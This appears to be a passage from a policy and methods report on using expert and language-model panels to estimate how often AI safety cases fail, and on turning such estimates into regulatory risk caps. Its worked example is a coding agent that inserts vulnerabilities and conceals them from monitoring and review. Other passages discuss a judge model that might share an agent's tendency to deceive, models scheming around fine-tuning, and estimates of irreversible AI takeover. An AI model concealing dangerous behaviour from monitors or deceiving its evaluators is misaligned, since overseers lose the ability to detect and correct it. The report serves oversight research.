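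The study's core team declared no competing interests and excluded authors who had them from the design and analysis. It acknowledged that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argued that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limited the influence of individual interests. These measures stop one person from openly steering the result, but they don't remove an interest that many panellists share, and aggregate figures could hide it. Many panellists are also named as authors, which gives them some stake in how much attention the findings receive.

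Selection is even stronger in a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Attendees had already chosen careers based on the idea that existential risks are serious, and the organisers then selected whom to invite. The public data cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Any difference between the two surveys' results could come from who was asked rather than from events between 2023 and 2026. The summit survey is useful for learning what leaders in AI safety believe, but a regulator should not treat it as the view of AI researchers in general.

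### Inside knowledge and OpenAI's outside assessors

If organisers excluded everyone with a stake, the panel would lose the people who know the most. The coding agent's developers know which tests they skipped, how often the monitoring system was down and which of its alarms the staff have learned to ignore. The briefing pack may include little of this.

Outsiders on a short visit can miss a great deal. The team that investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

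OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offer a way to test whether outsiders can gain inside knowledge and still judge independently. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

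*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can use a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documentation. A panel would need this kind of knowledge to judge how often a developer's tests miss a dangerous property. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says the pilot does not provide this.

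Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Declining payment removes the most obvious financial stake, but Transluce hopes to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI controls the access it would need. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a closer relationship with OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its work. The newsletter thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

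OpenAI also has a say in who takes part. It must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before outsiders see unreleased models, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a critic. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not pre-approved, NPR reported. Under that rule, an employee who thinks a safeguard is failing may hesitate to say so. Thezvi sees a further deterrent in OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

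The assessors have more freedom to publish than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Apollo has similar terms, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both can publicly explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. The new terms are clearly better for readers, but the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI's policy has changed, because the assessors are different and are doing different work.

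The remaining limits matter most for failures that only insiders can see. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an assessor with this kind of agreement joined the panel on the coding agent and answered 50% because of something she had seen in an unreleased model. She could not explain her answer, so the other members would have to trust her or ignore her. Panels use discussion to find out whether an unusual answer reflects a mistake or a discovery, and in this case it would be of little use. The panel could avoid this problem only if every member had the same access and the same duty of confidentiality.

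By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about what access had been promised. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of narrowing the whole assessment to one part of a model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused. Both have a stake, since Apollo's reputation depends on reaching a credible conclusion and OpenAI would benefit from a favourable one.

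The research group Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If it does, a panel should widen its range and should not treat the report as weak evidence of safety because Apollo found nothing.

So far, the agreements support using insiders' knowledge more than giving insiders a vote. Outsiders can learn much of what a developer knows, but the developer still decides how much they see and whom they meet.

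### Disclosure, payment and recruitment

The simplest remedy is to have every panel member declare their interests. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships and recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

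Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, students estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the students guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the students guessed too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the students knew about the conflict. The students discounted the advice, but not by enough. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the students had been warned.

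Readers who learn that a panellist owns shares in the developer know which way to adjust, but not how far. Disclosing what evidence was missing can be more useful. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If an assessor asked to test the monitoring system at night and the developer refused, a panel would know which part of its estimate lacked evidence.

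Changing who pays may do more than disclosure. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had previously chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it did not. The plants also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the result. The auditors' readings could also be rechecked, but nobody can recheck an opinion about a rare failure.

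Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on similar payment models for AI audits, and for standard terms that would stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. AI companies currently choose their own outside reviewers. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations over what those reviewers could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluator firms. This gives a new evaluator good reason to avoid offending the company, at least at first.

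Organisers can also recruit people whose interests conflict. Suppose the panel on the coding agent has two of the developer's staff who answer 5.9%, two campaigners who answer 50% and one disinterested expert who answers 20%. The median and the geometric mean of odds are 20%, but the arithmetic mean is 26.4%, which makes the total over three stages 2.3 times too high. Even when the two groups skew the odds by equal factors in opposite directions, the skews don't cancel in an arithmetic mean, because the high answers are further from 20% than the low ones.

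Real skews are unlikely to match so neatly, and organisers can't measure them in advance. A balanced panel is still better than one drawn from a single camp, because each side has a motive to look for flaws in the other's evidence. But the organisers decide what counts as balance. If they reserve two seats for each camp, that choice partly determines the result, and people with no strong view may get few seats or none.

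### Separating those who supply evidence from those who judge it

Earthquake specialists have developed a way to use interested experts without simply averaging their opinions. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why and concluded in 1997 that much of the disagreement came from how the studies had used their experts. The procedure it recommended, which now carries its name, gives people separate roles:

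- resource experts supply data and explain its limits;
- proponents argue for a particular model or interpretation;
- evaluators question them, compare the alternatives and judge how much support each has;
- a peer review panel checks both the technical work and the process.

The evaluators then build a distribution that represents the range of technically defensible interpretations, given the evidence. It should not merely reflect their favourite models or average everything the proponents said.

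For the coding agent, the developer's engineers would serve as resource experts, who present the test logs and answer questions about the monitoring system but do not estimate the chance of failure. Chen could argue as a proponent that missed agents are mostly good at concealment, and Bram that gaps in the tests explain most misses. Evaluators with no ties to the developer, its rivals or its critics would then estimate each stage. If the three interested members of the skewed panel had served as resource experts, only the two answers of 20% would have counted, and the total would have been correct.

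This seems the best available way to use inside knowledge, because the panel can learn what the developer knows without counting the developer's opinion. But a resource expert can still leave out damaging evidence, and an evaluator can't ask about a test nobody has mentioned. The evaluators would therefore need the right to inspect records themselves, and OpenAI's assessors are still negotiating over that kind of access. Suitable evaluators may also be scarce, since many people who understand AI safeguards work for a developer, receive its money or campaign about its products.

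A sponsor has a stake in the result even when the study separates roles. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric sponsored a SSHAC study of its own Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The peer review panel is meant to guard against undue influence, but a company that pays for the study can still affect its schedule and budget.

### Anonymity, scoring and results by group

Anonymity mainly helps by discouraging experts from shading their answers away from what they believe. An engineer who thinks the safeguards are weak may say so if her manager will never see her answer. Anonymity can't change what she believes, or make up for the absence of colleagues who were not invited. It can also make shading easier, because nobody can later hold an expert responsible for an implausibly low estimate. The organisers should therefore know who gave each answer, even if readers and the developer don't.

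Rewards for accuracy are also meant to discourage shading, but the expert's other interests may outweigh them. Suppose an expert receives $1,000, minus $1,000 times the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Her expected payment is highest if she states the probability she believes. If she believes 20% but says 5.9%, she loses on average 1,000 × (0.200 − 0.059)², or about $20. An employee with shares in the developer could easily gain more than that from a favourable result. The organisers must also be able to observe the outcome, which rules out such rewards for most of the failures the panel was set up to estimate.

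Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions can give more influence to those who are well informed but biased. An expert with a stake in the result can also answer the seed questions carefully, earn a high weight, and then slant the answers that nobody will check.

Reporting results by group lets readers see the effect of the panel's composition, though it does not correct the skew. For the skewed panel, the analyst would report 5.9% per stage and a total of 0.02% for the three members with a stake, and 20% per stage and a total of 0.8% for the other two. A reader who saw only the pooled total of 0.15% would not know that the two groups' totals differed by a factor of 39.

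People who repeat pooled figures can easily leave this information out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the 2022 tournament for a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the AI experts' median, and the paper omits the superforecasters' figure, which was about an eighth as high.

On a panel of five, a group may have only one member, whose answers colleagues could identify. The organisers could promise to publish a group's answers only if it has at least two members, or show the breakdown only to the regulator. They should also define the groups before seeing any answers, so that an analyst can't keep regrouping the members until the disagreement disappears.

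## Language models as panel members

Organisers who cannot find enough disinterested experts could use language models as some of the panel members. An analyst describes several imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and has a model answer the panel's questions once in each role, or persona. These simulated experts are cheap and always available, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions whose answers are easier to check than whether a safety case will fail.

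### Cost and repetition

A three-round Delphi study with human experts usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi*, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The paper repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with five personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes, for $11. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 took the same time and cost $76.

An analyst can also repeat the exercise when the evidence changes. The same researchers reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, this time with observations published later, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. If the coding agent's developer found a fault in its monitoring system, an analyst could have new estimates the same day. Human experts would have to meet again and might anchor on their earlier answers.

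### The language-model Delphi of February 2025

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an early attempt to use simulated experts on a safety case. The team ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided 40 roles among them, including economists, policy analysts and futurists. It used a setting that made the answers more random, to get a variety of views. The procedure had four steps:

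1. Each copy read about a possible event and gave a probability that it would happen.
2. The software calculated the mean and standard deviation of the answers, and stopped if the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points.
3. Otherwise, each copy received a summary of the answers and gave a new probability, for up to five rounds in total.
4. The software averaged the answers, giving more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

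The last step is questionable, because a copy that corrects a mistake after the first round loses influence.

The team first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the test. The simulated panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had six months more news to draw on. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

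The team then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in a template for a cyber misuse case would hold. It ran the whole procedure ten times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation across those runs.

| Defeater | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
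| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers see too little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Seven of the eight means lie within 11 points of each other, so they give little help in deciding which doubt matters most. The short descriptions also don't specify what would make a defeater true. For example, some serious attacks will surely stay undisclosed, but this undermines the safety case only if it happens often enough to hide a real danger. The team expected developers to reduce or remove most of these doubts with further work, so the figures don't describe the failure rate of a finished case.

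### Tests since then

*Scalable Delphi* tested five newer models on questions with known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's result on a hacking benchmark and had five personas predict it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results. The predictions became far worse when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were using knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

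The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers had not asked for ranges at a stated confidence level, and they warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. An analyst who fitted beta distributions to the ranges could easily make the distributions too narrow.

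Comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues (2025) asked two human panels how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so a close match with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

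### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI used five personas of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside its nine human experts on the ransomware model. Each persona answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

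SaferAI's model multiplies these factors, so the gaps compound. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

The close match on probabilities is encouraging for safety cases, because all three stages of the coding-agent example are probabilities. However, SaferAI had given both groups the same estimate of each step's chance of success without AI. Some of the agreement may come from this shared starting point, which a panel assessing a new safeguard would usually not have.

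The simulated experts also made mistakes that a facilitator would question. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although the prompt specified that the more capable AI could do both. For its other eight scenarios, SaferAI used only simulated experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values. The estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected damage in two of these scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies.

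SaferAI attributes this partly to estimates that AI tools would get in attackers' way, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. A narrow range can lower the mean, as in this invented example. A PERT distribution with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100 has a mean of 23.3. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the mean falls by more than half, to 10.8.

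An analyst can't correct such errors by raising every simulated estimate, because some are already higher than the human experts'. When *Scalable Delphi* repeated the ransomware study, the experts' median estimate of the number of attackers, in the scenario with the most capable AI, was 30. GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175, almost six times the experts' figure. Another Anthropic model, with SaferAI's prompts, tended to give lower figures than the experts did.

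### Agreement between copies of one model

SaferAI's simulated experts varied less than its human ones, and the defeater estimates changed by only a few points from run to run. The procedures therefore seem fairly repeatable, but copies of one model share its training data and its errors. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the model's average answer. If the standard deviation between runs were 6 points, 1,000 runs would estimate that average to within about 0.2 points, even if the average were 30 points from the true value.

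Estimates depend less on the persona than on the model. On the ransomware questions, different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 points after they had received a summary of one another's answers. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The personas of one model can therefore agree almost completely on an estimate that differs noticeably from another model's.

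One question about ransoms shows how this agreement can be wrong. According to SaferAI's worksheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the average payment among victims who paid. Four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Claude personas instead started from $165,000, the average when victims who paid nothing are included, so using models from two developers did not prevent the mistake.

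The discussion round made the Claude panel's answers worse. The one persona that had read the question as intended lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after noting that it was unusually high. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment. After the researchers reworded the question, every persona's initial answer was within 6% of $550,000. This suggests that simulated experts could play a modest but useful role by letting a facilitator test the questions before the human panel meets.

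In the 100-question test, GPT-4o-mini tended to be wrong more often when its copies disagreed, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. *Scalable Delphi* recommends looking at disagreement in the first round and between different models, because the final spread of answers within one panel understates the uncertainty.

Simulated experts also shouldn't receive one vote each. In the session on the invented coding agent, the five human experts' final medians for the review stage averaged 46%. If an analyst added 50 personas of one model, all answering 20%, the mean would fall to 22.4%, and the model would have ten-elevenths of the weight. Counting the model as one expert would give a mean of 41.7%. Reporting the model's answer separately would be better still, because readers could see how far it differed from the humans' answers.

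*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests showing the models' estimates and reasons to a human panel, which could speed up the discussion and bring in neglected arguments. The humans should still answer privately first, so that they don't anchor on the models' estimates.

### A developer's model judging the developer's case

If the coding agent's developer uses its own language model as the panel, the same organisation trains the model, writes the briefing, chooses the personas and decides which results to publish. Even honest staff could keep adjusting the prompt until the answer looked reasonable to them.

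A developer can shift a result without changing the prompt by choosing among runs. If a procedure gives 67% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the lowest of ten runs will typically be about 58%. Choosing among models can shift the result far more, as with the estimates of 27 and 175 attackers. An outside body could prevent such selection by fixing the models, the wording and the number of runs in advance, and publishing every answer.

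*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers may reason towards the conclusion they want, and recommends outside challengers who set out to find flaws. The developer's own model would still not be an outsider if it were given the persona of a critic. If the same training methods produced both the coding agent and the model that judges it, the judge may overlook the kinds of vulnerability that the agent inserts, and could even share the agent's tendency to deceive.

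None of these studies measured whether a model favours its own developer. In the table of defeaters, the 19% estimate for scheming is by far the lowest and the only one about deception by AI models, but it may be correct. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the risk from an AI at roughly Claude Sonnet 4.5's own level on one benchmark. Its low estimates are not good evidence of favouritism either, because the prompt described a hypothetical AI and the estimates were also low for a much stronger one. A direct test would give models from several developers the same safety case under different company names and check whether each model was more lenient when the case named its own developer.

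### Forecasts with known outcomes

Language models have become much better at forecasting public events. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested them on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the human crowd but were well behind superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that by July 2026 the best AI forecasters and the best humans were too close to say which was better. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI system came third. The leading systems add research tools and detailed instructions to an ordinary model, so a model given only a persona may do worse.

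Language models still have difficulty estimating ranges. *QuantSightBench* (2026) had models forecast quantities as 90% intervals. All were overconfident, and even the best model's intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time. If that model's errors roughly followed a normal distribution, its intervals would have to be at least 28% wider to reach 90%. The correction for a safety case could be quite different, because the questions are different.

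A safety case may fail without anyone noticing, whereas an election has a public result and forecasters can study many earlier ones. The panel also has to estimate a conditional rate, and *Scalable Delphi* points out that a single outcome is consistent with a wide range of such rates. Astral Codex Ten warns that there is much less evidence about how AI forecasters handle long-term or very unusual events.

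Forecasting contests are also poor at detecting errors in small probabilities. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 1% understates the risk fivefold but on average scores only 0.0016 worse than one who always answers 5%. It would take about 475 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. A model could therefore do very well in a contest of fifty questions and still be badly wrong about rare failures.

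A few questions with known answers are closer to the claims in a safety case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial that measured how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. A developer might cite such a result to argue that its model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

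All of those forecasters were human, but researchers could ask language models similar questions before the results of the next trial come out. They could also ask models to predict the results of experiments in which researchers plant flaws in practice safety cases. Several dozen such questions would be a more relevant test of a simulated panel than another set of questions about elections, though they would cover only the failures that researchers know how to create.

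## Using the estimate to permit or stop an AI system

A panel's estimate can stop a release only if someone has decided how to use it. Suppose a regulator must approve the tests, review and safeguards for the invented coding agent before the developer begins. It will approve them only if an agent with the dangerous property would have less than a 1% chance of getting through all three stages and causing harm. The mean estimate is 0.8% if the stages' failure rates are independent and 1.47% if they share one unknown, such as how well dangerous agents conceal what they do. The regulator would approve under the first assumption and refuse under the second, even though the experts' distribution for each stage is the same in both cases.

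### Mean, percentile or whole distribution

The regulator also has to choose which feature of the distribution to limit.

| Condition for approval | Independent stages | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Median below 1% | 0.56%, approve | 0.64%, approve |
| Mean below 1% | 0.8%, approve | 1.47%, refuse |
| 95th percentile below 1% | 2.3%, refuse | 5.7%, refuse |
| At most a 1% chance that the risk is above 5% | 0.3%, approve | 6.5%, refuse |

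A limit on the median gives the least protection. Ben saw a 10% chance that half of a developer's safety cases fail and a 90% chance that none do, so his median is zero. It would still be zero if he saw a 10% chance that every case fails.

The mean is the right figure for a single decision if the regulator cares only about expected harm. The regulator can then ignore the rest of the distribution, but it also needs the chance that the agent has the dangerous property, which the 1% cap leaves out. If that chance is 10%, the overall chance of harm is 0.08% with independent stages and 0.147% with a shared unknown. If the harm would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $40,000 in the first case and $73,500 in the second. The regulator should therefore approve a release with benefits worth $60,000 in the first case and refuse it in the second.

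The upper tail matters when losses grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose a regulator accepts 20 safety cases from one developer. Ben and Anna both expect one failure, and Anna is sure that the failure rate is 5%. Anna puts the chance of five or more failures at 0.3%, while Ben puts it at 9.9%. If the public could recover from one or two failures but not from five, Ben's distribution should worry the regulator far more.

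The tail also matters when the regulator can wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose a release earns $6 million and a failure costs $100 million. Anna and Ben both expect a net gain of $1 million, so either would allow the release. If a test could show whether the developer's method has the flaw, Ben could release the system only after a clean result, which would raise his expected gain to 0.9 × $6 million, or $5.4 million. The test is therefore worth up to $4.4 million to Ben and nothing to Anna.

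A regulator that distrusts the experts' ranges might cap the 95th percentile to leave a margin for error, but this cap can miss a serious risk. If an expert sees a 4% chance that harm is certain and a 96% chance that it is impossible, the 95th percentile is zero. Capping the mean or the chance of very high risk would catch this case. A percentile cap also penalises honesty about uncertainty, because a wider range makes refusal more likely.

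Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread around a central estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe matters at least as much as the estimate, because most models have several steps. This is true if the central estimate is a median, or if the decision-maker can wait for evidence. For a single decision about expected harm, a correctly calculated mean already includes the effect of the spread.

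### The AI Futures Project's cap on company risk

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, posted *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The paper proposes a cap on the risk from entire AI companies, the most demanding of its four options for slowing frontier AI in the United States. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a limit on the models that companies may use to automate their own research.

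Under the cap, several outside assessors with an employee's level of access to each company would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a limit, such as 1% per month. A company near the limit could slow down, switch to safer but less efficient methods, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved. The AI Futures Project prefers the cap in principle to limits on computing power because it rewards slowing down only when that reduces risk.

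The proposed limit of 1% per month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an event that could include human extinction. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks companies may struggle to meet even a 1% limit while AI is advancing very quickly.

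A monthly cap on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. If slower progress stretches the dangerous period to 30 months and the companies still run the full 1% each month, the chance rises to 60%. To limit the total, a regulator would have to lower the monthly cap as the period grew longer, or set one cap for the whole period.

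### Who produced the 75% and the 40%

The 1% limit comes from a worked example. The dangerous period begins with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In the example, the assessors judge that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the cap could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

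These assessors are imaginary, and the AI Futures Project offers their figures "for the sake of example". It describes itself as highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. No expert panel produced either figure, and neither is based on stages, ranges or fitted distributions.

*AI 2040*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in July, doesn't rest on an expert panel either. It describes "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, which the project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide on a company blog, reports that the risk figures in a supplement are the personal medians of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. Lifland put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% in a race, 45% with domestic regulation and 72%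 under Plan A, which implies takeover chances of 75%, 55% and 28%. He was "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, but he was confident that Plan A is much better than racing, sabotaging China or regulating only at home.

Lifland's 75% for a race matches the August example. His 55% for domestic regulation is above the example's 40%, although the regulation he had in mind may not have included a risk cap.

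Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen, with answers for Plan A ranging from 3% to 15%. These are colleagues' forecasts about politics, not estimates of how often a safeguard fails. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. That is about half the chance implied by Lifland's figure, though they may have been thinking of different events. All of these forecasters helped write the plan they were judging, so they have a stake in how it compares with the alternatives.

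### From a worked example to an economic model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan uses the 75% and the 40% in a model of how much faster three companies develop AI when they race than when a common rule binds them all. Developing AI sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stand to gain.

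Gan converts the 75% into a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.75), or 1.39, and the 40% into 0.51. He then imagines a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period. During the pause, safety research continues while capability research and the growth of computing power stop. He calculates that for this pause to reduce the hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, each year of safety research must cut the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

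Gan turns a guess about a risk cap into a measure of how well safety research works. He reports the underlying parameter to five significant figures, but the original guess was "around 40%". His formula implies that a year of safety research cuts later danger by about 70% if the guess is 35%, and by about 58% if it is 45%.

Gan's model keeps the two numbers and their source. Gan calls them judgments from a worked example, and warns that his inputs "are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". He also acknowledges that applying the 40% to a pause is his own assumption. But the model leaves out the assessors, their monthly decisions and the condition that the United States stays ahead of China. It also changes the event from an irreversible takeover to a catastrophic failure or loss of control. The original figures had no ranges, so the model has no expert uncertainty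 to include.

Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation with 25%, the probability a group of forecasters gave in 2022 that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. He lowers the probability under the safety-case regime from 40% to 10% so that the regime still cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion. The 10% therefore rests on the same assumption as the 40% about how well the regime would work.

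| Result in Gan's model | Higher case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Target for the safety-case regime | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two shares | 65% | 44% |

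The gap is the difference in risk between companies racing and companies following a common rule. Companies race partly because they compete for the prize and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. Competition for the prize explains more of the gap if Gan removes that competition first and then makes each company bear the full risk of its own research than if Gan takes these steps in the reverse order.

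On average, the contest is the larger of the two causes only in the higher case. Whether a government should reduce the prize for arriving early or make companies accountable for the risk they create could therefore depend on two inputs that no panel has estimated. Gan's finding that racing is faster and more dangerous than a common rule is more robust, since it holds in both cases.

The model can't reproduce the racing speed that Gan assumes if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. He cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, although a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the futures those researchers had in mind. The fit also fails if the target for the regime is above about 49%, and Lifland's estimate for domestic regulation implies 55%. Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value when the target is 50%, and removing the contest first still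 closes 89% of the gap.

Gan notes that in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt had also given a figure of 75% for a period of rapid progress with almost no safety effort. But Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected experts would be. Citing Gan's results as support for 75% would also be circular, because he started from that figure.

### The case against a numerical cap

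The history of the 75% figure should worry anyone who wants to write such estimates into law. In about three months, a number invented for an example became an input to a detailed model. An elicited number could become a legal test just as easily, with its assumptions hidden. For the coding agent, approval depends on whether the three stages share an unknown, and the regulator may never observe enough failures to find out. A developer denied a release for this reason could fairly object that an analyst's choice had decided the matter.

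The objection is stronger for catastrophes that have never happened. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in this field. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides they have seen. But they know of only one side with a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6.

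Lohn records such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the first case the expert claims to have all the relevant evidence, while in the second the expert has almost none and considers catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

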